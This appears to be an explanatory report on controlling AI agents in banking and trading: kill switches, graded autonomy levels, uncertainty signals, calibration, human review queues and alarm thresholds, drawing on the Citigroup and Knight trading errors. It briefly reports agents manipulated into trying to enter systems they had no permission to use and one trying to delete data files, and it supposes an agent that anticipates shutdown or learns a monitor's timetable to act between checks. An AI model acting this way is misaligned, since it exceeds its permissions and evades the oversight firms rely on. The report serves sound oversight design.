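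The trader checked the basket's value in a field that should have revealed the error, but a data feed was down and the system had replaced the missing price with −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks together. A second pop-up gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

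| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks at order entry | 291 | $196 billion |
| Left after checks in the trading system | 284 | $189 billion |
| Not suspended during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The sales began at about 8:57, and within five minutes an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. At 9:07 the trader noticed that the desk's reported position was wrong. It took several attempts to cancel the order, the last of which succeeded at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage would have been much greater if the execution program had not been spreading the sales over the whole day.

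The main missing control was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire order, but it would have let through a basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times as large as the trader intended.

The existing hard block stopped an order in a single stock only if it exceeded $2 billion. This limit was too high, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days later. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold for that move from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders on the day.

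Alerts were meant to catch what the limits missed, but the team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. They phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team emailed the replacements at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The bank had received repeated warnings about its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

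#### Why normal-sized orders get through

An AI agent would not tire of reading 711 warnings, but it might dismiss them as quickly as a person would if it were sure the order was right. Basket limits and duplicate checks would therefore be at least as useful for agents as they would have been at Knight and Citigroup.

These limits would do much less about correlated behaviour, because each firm's order may look normal. In the example of the six bond funds, each fund wants to sell £30 million of bonds, which is half a day's trading. Citigroup's limits included a soft block at 30% of a stock's average daily volume and, for some types of order, a hard block at 95%. With the same settings, each fund would get a warning that somebody could dismiss, and all six orders, totalling 300% of a day's trading, would go through.

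### When stopping is dangerous

A kill switch can leave a firm with an unfinished trade. Suppose an agent is buying £50 million of shares and selling £50 million of index futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. The firm stops the agent after it has bought all the shares but sold only £20 million of the futures. Cancelling the remaining orders leaves £30 million of the shares unprotected, and a 4% fall in the market would then cost the firm about £1.2 million.

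Citigroup had a similar problem in May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to place linked orders to buy and sell the same number at the same price. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and resubmitted it in two parts, the first of which went through. They did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without the matching sale, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

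Outside trading, stopping an AI system may harm customers. If a bank switches off an agent that checks payments for fraud, it must either hold the payments or release them unchecked. In February 2026, some members of the AI Consortium asked whether using a kill switch on one system could also impede payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The Bank and the FCA convene the consortium, whose members come from banks, technology firms and universities, to discuss AI.

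Members also discussed whether agents could act too quickly for kill switches and the usual routes for alerting managers. Those working on a separate topic thought preset circuit breakers might suit certain higher-risk uses of AI. The two views are compatible because an automatic control can keep up with an agent better than a manager can, but something still has to take over the agent's work.

Daníelsson (2025) is more pessimistic in *AI and financial stability*, arguing that firms cannot simply turn AI off once their systems depend on it, and that doing so might cause more disruption than leaving it running. AI systems at different institutions also interact, so stopping one may affect the others. An AI system might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. Automation can also remove junior jobs in risk and operations, gradually leaving a firm with fewer people able to oversee the system.

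The loss of staff could matter a great deal in the fraud example. Suppose the agent checks 20,000 payments an hour, and the fallback is a simple rule that releases small payments to people the customer has paid before. If the rule clears 90% of the total, staff must check the other 2,000. At 30 checks per person an hour, the bank needs 67 people. A bank that had cut the team to ten would clear only 300, and the queue would grow by 1,700 payments an hour.

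Daníelsson's argument is strongest for services like this, which have to run all day. It is weaker for an agent that looks for profitable trades, because a firm can usually stop making those for a few hours. It also does not show that a faulty system is safer left on. Knight would have been better off disconnecting its router at once, even though this would have interrupted some customers' orders.

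#### Fallbacks, partial stops and staged restarts

The European Commission's regulation addresses part of this problem. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and must have another way to manage outstanding orders and positions. It must test these arrangements every year. For an agent that holds half of a trade, the fallback could be a simple program that only sells the remaining futures. The program should not use the agent's model or price feed, since either could have caused the stop.

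A yearly test may be too infrequent for an agent whose supplier changes the model every few months. The firm should also rehearse the fallback at realistic volumes, because a fraud team that takes over for an hour on a quiet Sunday will learn little about whether it could cope on a payday.

Partial stops leave less work for the fallback. A firm might block only orders that increase the agent's position, or stop a single strategy or trading in a single share. Knight's faulty router handled about 1% of US share trading, compared with 10% for the whole company, so a switch for the router alone would have left most of the business running. A firm can also restrict an agent gradually before resorting to a full stop.

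A partial stop can fail if the firm has misunderstood the fault. At Knight, disconnecting only the eighth server would have worked at first, but not after staff had spread the problem to the other seven. Restricting an agent to sales that reduce a position would not help if its fault were selling too much. The firm therefore also needs a complete stop, and staff need the authority to use it without first proving what went wrong.

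Restarting should be slower than stopping. Staff first compare the firm's records with the exchange's to see what it owns and which orders are still active. They then find the cause and test the repair away from the live market, which Knight did not do. Under the EU standards, a designated person must re-enable a strategy that an execution throttle has switched off. The standards also require a firm to limit the number of securities, orders and venues before it deploys an algorithm, and the firm could set tighter, temporary limits for a restart. The agent in the first example might restart by trading the shares of only five companies, with a maximum order of £100,000 instead of its usual £2 million, and return to its normal limits only after a day without errors.

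## Reducing an AI system's autonomy when uncertainty rises

A firm whose only control over an agent is a kill switch will often use the switch too late, because stopping the agent also stops useful work. Automatic reductions in autonomy give the firm intermediate steps. They remove some of the agent's freedom as soon as there are signs that a situation is beyond its abilities, even before anybody knows whether it has made a mistake.

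### Five autonomy levels

The table shows one possible ladder of autonomy levels, with invented limits.

| Autonomy level | Trading | Payments | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts freely within limits | Places orders of up to £2 million | Releases or blocks payments of up to £10,000 | Approves or declines loans of up to £25,000 |
| Acts with smaller limits | Places orders of up to £200,000, in familiar securities only | Releases payments of up to £500 to people the customer has paid before | Approves loans of up to £5,000 to existing customers |
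| Proposes for approval | Drafts each order for a trader to approve | Recommends an action, and staff release or block the payment | Recommends an action, and a loan officer decides |
| Follows a fixed rule | An ordinary program completes existing hedges and opens no new positions | A rule releases small payments to known payees and holds the rest | A scorecard approves clear cases and refers the rest to staff |
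| Stopped | The firm cancels open orders, and traders take over | Payments wait for staff | Applications wait for staff |

The agent's goal is the same at every level of the ladder. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose how to reach the goal. Each step down removes some solution autonomy, and at the fixed-rule level the agent no longer uses its model to make decisions.

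The Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, also describes stepping down gradually in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft's description of kill switches includes "graduated degradation", in which a system passes from autonomous to human operation in stages. The draft also suggests restricting a poorly performing system to lower-risk areas until the concerns ease, which resembles the level with smaller limits.

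Many agents are still on the middle rung of the ladder. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used payment agents for recommendations, while people executed the transactions, although companies were working to automate execution. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" to prevail in the near term, with agents working as supervised co-pilots or as tightly constrained execution modules. Gong treats the depth of autonomy as a design choice that affects volatility and liquidity across the market, but the paper's data do not test this theoretical framework. A firm that uses a ladder can change the depth of autonomy during the day.

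As with order limits, separate software has to enforce the autonomy level. Members of the AI Consortium discussed such controls, called "execution boundaries", at their June meeting, according to the Bank of England's minutes. The level should also apply to the whole task, not just one program. Reed and colleagues point out that agents can recruit other AI systems as assistants, so a restricted agent could otherwise hand a large order to an assistant that still had the old limit.

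### Less autonomy, same exposure

Lowering an agent's autonomy does not by itself lower the firm's exposure, which is the amount it could lose if prices move. Suppose an agent manages £30 million of a retailer's bonds and is then restricted to proposing trades for approval. If the bonds fall 10% before anyone approves a sale, the firm loses £3 million, the same as if the agent had kept its full autonomy and made no trades.

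The firm has to decide separately what to do with the position. Holding the bonds avoids trading costs and avoids adding to the selling in a falling market, but the fund bears the whole loss if the price keeps dropping. The fund could hedge by buying protection against a fall in the bonds of similar companies. If the hedge offset 60% of the loss from a 10% fall, the fund would still lose £1.2 million, and the hedge would be of little use if only the retailer's bonds fell. Selling would end the exposure at a known cost, £900,000 if buyers demanded a 3% discount.

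Whether a fund should hold or sell its positions depends on whether it can wait. A fund with no debt and patient investors can usually hold, while one that faces a margin call may have to sell. Funds should not link sales automatically to the agent's autonomy level, because every rise in uncertainty would then trigger selling, much as falling prices did under portfolio insurance.

Restricting an agent can increase a firm's exposure. If an agent normally adjusts a hedge every ten minutes but each adjustment has to wait 40 minutes for approval, the hedge will gradually stop matching the position it is meant to protect. The firm could let the agent place risk-reducing orders without approval, with an hourly cap in case the agent's fault is selling too much. In lending, reducing the agent's autonomy affects only new decisions, so customers can still draw on credit it has already granted.

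### Signals that should move a system down

#### Inputs outside the tested range

The simplest check compares each input with the values in the agent's tests. If the agent has been tested on days when bond yields moved by up to 0.2 percentage points, a move of 0.35 should lower its autonomy. The check also has to cover combinations of inputs. An agent may have been tested on falling share prices and on falling bond prices, but only on days when the two moved in opposite directions. Those tests don't show how it behaves when both fall together.

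This signal detects new conditions before the agent makes errors in them. It misses lies in familiar language, because a false story about a retailer's accounts looks much like a true one. It also misses changes that the inputs don't capture. For example, the yield, the news and the volatility may all be within the tested range on a day when dealers have quietly cut how much they are willing to buy.

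#### Disagreement between different models

A firm can ask a second model from another company the same question and lower the agent's level of autonomy when the answers differ. In the earlier example of a replacement provider, the two models made 60 and 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and shared 30 of them. If each case has only two possible answers, the models disagree in 50 cases, and the check catches 30 of the main model's 60 mistakes. The other 30 are among the 950 cases where the models agree, an error rate of about 3.2%.

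An agreement check between two models misses the mistakes they share. These are also the worst mistakes for the market, because they are more likely to occur at other firms too. If only one model makes a mistake, a firm using a different model may well take the other side of the trade. The check is therefore much better at protecting one firm from its own model's quirks than at preventing correlated behaviour.

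#### Unstable answers to the same question

The firm can also ask one model the same question several times, with small changes in wording, and measure how often the answer changes. This test would have revealed the inconsistency of the models in Hansen and Lee's experiment, which traded differently when green no longer meant good news. Changing answers can also show that a question has no clear answer. In the European Central Bank's experiment, copies of one model disagreed about whether to leave a fund only when both choices were defensible.

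A few runs can make a model's answer look more stable than it is. If a model would choose to sell 70% of the time, there is about a 15% chance that at least nine out of ten runs give the same answer. More runs reduce this risk but cost more and slow the agent down. Repeated runs also can't detect a misreading that the model makes every time.

#### Recent errors

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can detect a problem whatever its cause, including a mistake that every model shares. Suppose an agent's price forecasts normally miss by more than 1% one time in ten. The firm would then expect two such misses in 20 forecasts. If nothing had changed, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so six would be a good reason to lower the agent's autonomy level.

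The drawback is that the errors have to happen first. A trading firm may learn of them within minutes, but a lender may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower repays. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so an agent can wrongly reject people without those mistakes being recorded as errors.

An agent's own trades can also hide its errors. If the six funds' agents all forecast that the retailer's bonds will fall and then sell them, the price falls. Each agent's recent record then looks excellent, although the forecast came true only because the agents acted on it.

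#### Failing data feeds

Ordinary software can check whether prices are missing, late or frozen, and whether two feeds agree. These checks are cheap to run and do not depend on any model's judgement. They would have caught the price of −1 that helped conceal the mistaken order at Citigroup. They miss wrong data that arrives on time, and comparing two feeds does not help if both come from the same news agency through different resellers. They can also raise false alarms for thinly traded bonds, since a price that has not moved for 20 minutes may simply mean that nobody has traded.

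#### When every signal is calm

Each signal misses something different, so a firm should usually apply the lowest level of autonomy that any one of them indicates. If it averaged them, four normal readings could offset the one that shows a broken price feed.

But all five can be normal while an agent makes a serious mistake. Suppose the news agency's story about the retailer is false. The story resembles thousands of others, so the inputs are within the tested range. A second model processes the same text and also recommends that the fund sell. The agent gives the same answer ten times out of ten, its recent forecasts were good, and the feed is on time. The agent therefore stays at the highest level of the ladder, as do the agents at the other five funds.

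The fund needs safeguards that do not depend on the agent's uncertainty. It could require confirmation from a separate source, such as the retailer's own statement, before any sale above a certain size. It could also limit sales to a share of the bond's normal trading volume. At the consortium's February meeting, one member suggested that errors may become so varied and hard to detect that firms will need to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs. Such monitoring might reveal that a £30 million sale is based on a single news story.

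### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

A much simpler approach is to ask the agent how confident it is. The Financial Stability Board's draft gives a low confidence score as one example of when a person should step in. Such a score is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 200 decisions but gets only 150 right, its accuracy is 75%. A rule that called a person whenever confidence fell below 80% would have let all 200 decisions through.

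Studies from 2025 found that language models were badly overconfident on hard questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked leading models difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence. Most got fewer than one in ten right, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was above 70 percentage points. These results exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that earlier models had failed, and newer models are far more capable. But a market crisis is also a hard case, and few models have seen one.

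Part of the cause is how developers train and test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models score better by guessing, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they should not answer.

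Developers can train models for calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a penalty equal to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a model with a 75% chance of being right states 90%, its expected penalty is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9², or 0.21. If it states 75%, the expected penalty is about 0.19, the lowest possible. Models trained this way became much better calibrated without losing accuracy.

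A bank that buys its model can instead correct the model's confidence scores. If answers scored at 90% have been right 75% of the time, the bank treats a score of 90% as 75%. It has to redo the correction for each new version of the model, and the correction may fail when conditions change. Asking the model to justify its score adds little, because a language model's explanation of its reasoning may be plausible but untrue, as Reed and colleagues warned in July 2026.

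### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors, rather than its own confidence estimates, to build an interval with a stated coverage rate, which is how often the interval should contain the true value. Suppose an agent forecasts the price at which it can sell a bond. The firm has recorded the size of the agent's last 99 forecast errors and wants 90% coverage.

1. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
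2. It adds one to the number of errors and multiplies by the coverage rate: 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. It finds the 90th smallest error, which in this example is 60p.
4. It adds this to the new forecast and subtracts it. For a forecast of £95, the interval runs from £94.40 to £95.60.

The next forecast's error will bring the total to 100. If conditions have not changed, that error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, although a less accurate one gets a wider interval.

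This basic version gives every forecast the same margin of 60p, however hard the price is to predict. The firm can fix this by dividing each past error by a measure of difficulty, such as the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at the time. If the 90th smallest result is 1.5, each new margin is 1.5 times the current gap, so a bond with a gap of 40p gets a margin of 60p and one with a gap of £2 gets £3. The firm might let the agent trade the first bond freely and require approval for the second.

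For a yes-or-no decision, the method produces a set of answers it cannot rule out. If the set for a loan application contains both "will repay" and "will default", the application goes to a loan officer.

#### Why the guarantee weakens in a crisis

The 90% is an average over all forecasts. If nine days in ten are calm, and the interval contains the true price 95% of the time on calm days but only 45% of the time on stressed days, the overall coverage is still 90%. The method would appear to the firm to work as promised, even though it fails 55% of the time on stressed days, when its accuracy matters most.

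The guarantee also requires the new error to come from the same conditions as the old ones, and a market crisis changes those conditions. Suppose the 99 errors come from a quiet quarter, and errors then triple in size. If they follow a bell curve, coverage drops from 90% to about 42%. Selling by the agent or by other firms' agents can cause such a change, because the price then depends on trades that were not in the earlier record.

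#### The adaptive version

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version that adjusts to change in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After every forecast, it updates the miss rate used to build the next interval:

new miss rate = old miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − result)

The result is 1 if the true price fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ sets how fast the rate adjusts. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.02, a miss lowers the rate by 1.8 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.2, so it takes nine hits to undo one miss.

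Starting from 10%, a single miss lowers the rate to 8.2%, and the firm uses the 92nd smallest error instead of the 90th. After five misses in a row the rate is 1%, and the firm uses the largest of the 99 errors. A sixth miss takes the rate below zero. The method then needs an error larger than any on record, so it can no longer give a finite interval. This is a natural point to take the decision away from the agent.

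Over a long period, the share of misses approaches 10% even if the market keeps changing. With these settings, it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of that target after 4,600 forecasts. That guarantee is of little use in the first hour of a crisis, when several misses in a row may already have cost the firm a lot of money. A higher γ speeds up the reaction but makes the intervals fluctuate more on ordinary days. The method also requires the result soon after each forecast, so it suits bond prices much better than loans.

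### Can people take over the work?

Every signal that lowers an agent to the proposal level creates work for the person who must approve its decisions. In a hypothetical example, a trading desk's agents make 300 decisions an hour. On an ordinary day, 5% of them, or 15 an hour, need approval from the one trader on duty. Each takes three minutes to check, so the trader can handle 20 an hour.

The trader has enough time overall, but if orders arrive at random and checking times also vary randomly, an order takes about 12 minutes on average from arrival to decision. If 19 orders an hour need approval, the average rises to an hour, although the trader can still in principle keep up. Delays therefore become a problem well before the work exceeds the trader's capacity.

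On a stressed day, uncertainty rises for all the agents at once, and 30% of their decisions need approval.

| | Ordinary day | Stressed day |
|---|---|---|
| Orders needing approval per hour | 15 | 90 |
| Orders one trader can check per hour | 20 | 20 |
| Growth in the queue per hour | None on average | 70 |
| Orders waiting after three hours | A few | 210 |
| Traders needed to keep up | 1 | 5 |

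After three hours, a new order would have to wait more than ten hours to be checked. If the agents then returned to normal, the trader could check only five queued orders an hour, so clearing the queue would take 42 hours. Even five traders might not be enough, because checks are likely to take longer in a crisis. At six minutes each, 90 orders an hour would keep nine people busy without a break.

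If the staff cannot keep up, most of the orders expire, which effectively stops the agents even though nobody has decided to stop them. If the trader instead speeds up to approve 90 orders an hour alone, they have 40 seconds for each. This leads to rubber-stamping, or approving orders without really judging them. Rubber-stamping may be worse than having no approval step, because the firm believes that somebody has checked the orders.

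#### Making approval worth having

The firm can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which orders a trader should check. If the 18 largest of the 90 orders make up 80% of the value, one trader could check those properly and leave the rest to a fixed rule. Each proposal should have a deadline and a stated outcome if nobody answers. A proposal for a new investment might lapse, while one for a hedge might pass to the fixed rule.

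The length of the review queue should be a trigger for lowering autonomy levels. Once proposals wait longer than their prices stay valid, moving another agent to the proposal level adds no real oversight, so the firm should move it straight to the fixed rule. The firm should also count its reviewers across all desks, since several desks may rely on the same three specialists.

The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests detecting rubber-stamping by looking for people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. But a high approval rate may only mean that the agent is good. The firm could find out by mixing in proposals it knows to be wrong. If reviewers approve eight out of 20 of these, approval is a weak safeguard even when the queue is short. The draft also recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, which would help because a trader paid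 for volume has little reason to slow down.

### What the AI Consortium and the Financial Stability Board propose

In June 2026, the AI Consortium's working group on contagion proposed a taxonomy of firm-level responses as a starting point for understanding how AI could spread stress through the financial system. The Bank of England's minutes do not list the taxonomy's categories, but the consortium planned to publish its working groups' work later in the year. The group also distinguished contagion that spreads within minutes of a provider's outage from correlated errors that build up slowly and may show only when somebody compares firms. A firm could detect the outage from its own signals but would probably miss the slow errors.

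Another of its groups, on novel uses of AI, set out four steps for handling failures: identify the type of failure, detect it through observable signs, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. Suppose a supplier updates a lending model without telling the firm. The sign might be a jump in rejections from 20% to 35% in one morning with no change in the applicants. The evidence would be the version number and a rerun of some old applications, and the control would be to move the agent to the proposal level. This order works well for planning, but during an actual failure the firm should lower the agent's level first and finish the diagnosis afterwards, because the agent could make hundreds more decisions in the meantime. These are the members' own views, not Bank or FCA policy.

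Consortium members also observed that having a person in the loop may not be practical everywhere, and some regulators seem to agree. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

The board nevertheless asked for more human oversight in its final guidance, published on 15 October. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, the board called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The board dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not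 reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The June draft describes "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its guardrails. A named manager could be accountable for the autonomy levels and triggers without approving individual trades, while a trader approved only the orders that a trigger had sent back. The draft also suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. This would usefully complement uncertainty signals, because a person would review a large payment even if the agent and every other model reported low uncertainty.

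According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final guidance consists of 12 voluntary practices, including human oversight, which firms can adapt to their size and risks. The guidance also identifies the loss of staff skills as a risk, a concern similar to Daníelsson's warning about automation and oversight.

In one of the board's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A manipulated agent may still be confident and its data feeds may be working properly, so a firm should also lower an agent's autonomy level after any attempt to exceed its permissions, even if other software blocked the attempt.

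## Setting the thresholds

Every trigger needs a threshold. If a firm sets it too low, the trigger will keep restricting agents that work properly, and if it sets it too high, the trigger will fire only after an agent has done damage. The choice starts with how rare real trouble is, because that determines how far an alarm can be trusted.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent goes seriously wrong on one trading day in 1,260, or about once in five years. Its monitor catches 99% of those days and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,260 days, the firm can expect about one true alarm and 13 false ones, so any given alarm has only about a 7% chance of being true.

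Catching every event instead of 99% of them would barely change that figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% a day would raise it to 44%.

A firm can easily get more false alarms than it planned. A monitor that runs every five minutes makes 78 checks in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 54% of ordinary days will have at least one. Combining signals also increases false alarms. If a firm lowers an agent's autonomy whenever any of five independent signals fires, and each fires falsely on 1% of days, it will have about 62 false alarms for each true event. The firm should therefore decide how many false alarms it can accept in a year and divide that total among its signals and checks.

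### When an intervention pays

Thirteen false alarms may still be a fair price for one true one. Let C be the cost of a needless intervention, B the net loss that a justified intervention avoids, and p the probability that the trouble is real. On average, intervening gains pB and costs (1−p)C. It pays when pB is larger than (1−p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C+B)

If C is 1 and B is 40, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%. The alarm in the example is well above it, at 7%. Over five years, the needless interventions cost 12.6 and the justified one saves 39.6 on average. The firm has a net gain of 27, even though 93% of its interventions were needless.

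Weather forecasters use a slightly different form of the same rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, recommends acting when the probability exceeds C/L, where L is the whole loss that protection prevents. The two forms agree because B is net of the cost of intervening, so L equals C + B. The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses it to decide when to send AI answers for review. A 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not one that costs 40%.

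Each step on a ladder of autonomy levels needs its own threshold. Suppose smaller order limits cost 0.2 when needless and save 20 when justified, while a complete stop costs 5 and saves 45. The smaller limits are worth imposing when the probability that they are justified exceeds about 1%. If a complete stop were the only option, its threshold would be 10%. Because the firm could use the smaller limits instead, the stop has to justify an extra cost of 4.8 with an extra saving of 25, which raises its threshold to about 16%. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) treats graded warnings in a similar way, with a separate protective action at each threshold.

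Estimating C and B is harder than calculating the threshold from them. C should include staff time as well as lost trades, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends weighing the review workload openly against missed events, false alarms and delay. B depends heavily on a few extreme cases. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) derives a threshold of the same form for a firm that cares mainly about its worst outcomes, but takes the costs from those outcomes. If B averages 40 but reaches 400 in the worst cases, and C stays at 1, using the worst-case B lowers the threshold from 2.4% to 0.25%.

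A firm's own B also leaves out other people's losses. If its agent's forced sales would cost other investors a further 60, and a needless stop would cost them nothing, the right threshold for the market as a whole is about 1%.

Authorities face the same choice when they try to predict financial crises. In *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), a policymaker chooses a threshold by weighting the share of crises missed against the share of calm periods with a false alarm. Those weights can mislead when crises are rare. If there were one crisis in 1,260 days, giving the two shares equal weight would treat a missed crisis as 1,259 times as bad as a false alarm.

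### The price of a faster alarm

A monitor that waits for more evidence before raising an alarm gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fault. Quickest detection is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off.

The price forecasts of the agent from the last section normally miss by more than 1% one time in ten, and a fault could raise this to three times in ten. The monitor keeps a running score. A miss is three times as likely under the fault, so each miss adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Each accurate forecast subtracts about 0.25, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.7. The score never drops below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches log(1/α), where α is roughly the number of false alarms per forecast the firm will accept.

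With an α of one in 1,000, the alarm level is 6.9, so even an unbroken run of misses would take seven forecasts to trigger the alarm. Once the fault has begun, the score rises on average by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154, per forecast. This average is D, the information in each observation. The expected delay is roughly log(1/α)/D, which here is 6.9/0.154, or 45 forecasts.

| False alarms accepted | Delay if the miss rate rises to 30% | Delay if it rises to 50% |
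|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 forecasts | 30 forecasts | 9 forecasts |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 18 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds 15 forecasts to the expected delay in detecting the milder fault, so false alarms can be made rare with fairly little extra delay. If the agent makes 300 forecasts an hour, one false alarm per 1,000 forecasts means one about every three hours, which would be intolerable. Cutting the rate to one per 100 trading days, or 195,000 forecasts, raises the expected delay only from 45 forecasts to 79, or from 9 minutes to 16.

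*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates the classical result that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest worst-case delay any rule can achieve is about log(1/α)/D. A firm might instead limit the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period, such as a year. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) finds that the minimum delay then also grows with the logarithm of the period's length.

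#### Getting more from each check

The other way to shorten the delay is to raise D by choosing better things to measure. Adding monitors helps less if they make the same errors. Nagaraj and Lee show that detection has a floor like the one for shared models. Ten monitors carry ten times as much information as one if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 times as much if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of monitors can carry more than twice as much as one. Ten monitors that all read one market feed have errors that are about this correlated, or more so.

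Nagaraj and Lee also recommend monitoring the orders an agent attempts as well as its resulting position. If a limit keeps blocking the agent's sales, its position looks steady despite the fault, but the blocked orders show the problem immediately.

Nagaraj and Lee find that the timing of the checks affects the worst case but not the average amount of evidence. If four monitors each check once a minute at the same moment, the firm can go up to 60 seconds without a check. Staggering them evenly cuts that gap to 15 seconds. An agent that learned the timetable could still act between checks, so they suggest shifting each check by a random amount within its slot, which lengthens the longest possible gap to 30 seconds.

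### Whether the alarm comes in time

An accurate alarm is useless if the agent has already broken its limit. Nagaraj and Lee's condition is that detection and reaction together must take less time than the agent needs to leave its safe range. They estimate the detection time as:

Δ × [½ + log(1/α)/D]

Here Δ is the time between checks and D is the information in each check. The half is there because a fault begins, on average, midway between two checks.

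In their example, a trading agent's leverage (its borrowing relative to its capital) is 2 units below the limit. A fault raises it by 0.1 units a second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. D is 0.2, α is one in 1,000, and the software reacts in 0.05 seconds.

| | Checks every 0.1 seconds | Checks every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3.5 seconds | 17.5 minutes |
| Reaction | 0.05 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
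| Time to leave the safe range | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Checks can be at most about 0.57 seconds apart to pass. Accepting more false alarms would not make the slow monitor pass, because the agent can cross the limit between checks. The firm has to check more often, keep the agent further from its limit or slow it down. A cap that halved the rate at which leverage can rise would give the monitor 40 seconds instead of 20.

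The same test applies to human response times. If a trader has to confirm the stop and takes two minutes, even the fast monitor fails. In the earlier test with corrupted output, the system reached its limit after 25 minutes, but the first alarm came after 40.

A firm should leave a wide margin, since the formula gives an average and some detections will take much longer. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations differed from the formula by about 14%. The formula also assumes that the fault lasts until the monitor detects it, so an agent that misbehaves for two seconds and then recovers may go undetected. All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has published measurements of D or of the speed of failure for real trading agents, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem.

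### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions leave no time to react. If irreversible errors arrive at random at an average rate of Λ, the chance of at least one by time T is 1−e^(−ΛT). For example, if a payments agent sends a large, unrecoverable sum to the wrong account once in 1,000 working days on average, the chance of at least one such payment in a 250-day year is 1−e^(−0.25), or 22%. Nagaraj and Lee find that this chance stays the same however many monitors the firm has and however often they check.

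Nagaraj and Lee's result depends almost entirely on their assumption that the error is instantaneous and that its rate depends only on which actions the agent can take. Under that assumption, monitoring cannot intercept the error, and the result follows directly. They found the same probability under every monitoring policy in their simulation, but they generated the errors independently of the monitoring, so the simulation could not test the assumption.

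The argument for the assumption is that a monitor learns of an instantaneous event only when it happens. That is right for errors that come without warning, but some agents may behave oddly first. If half of the wrong payments followed an hour of strange behaviour, and the monitor always stopped the agent within that hour, the rate would halve and the yearly chance would fall to 12%.

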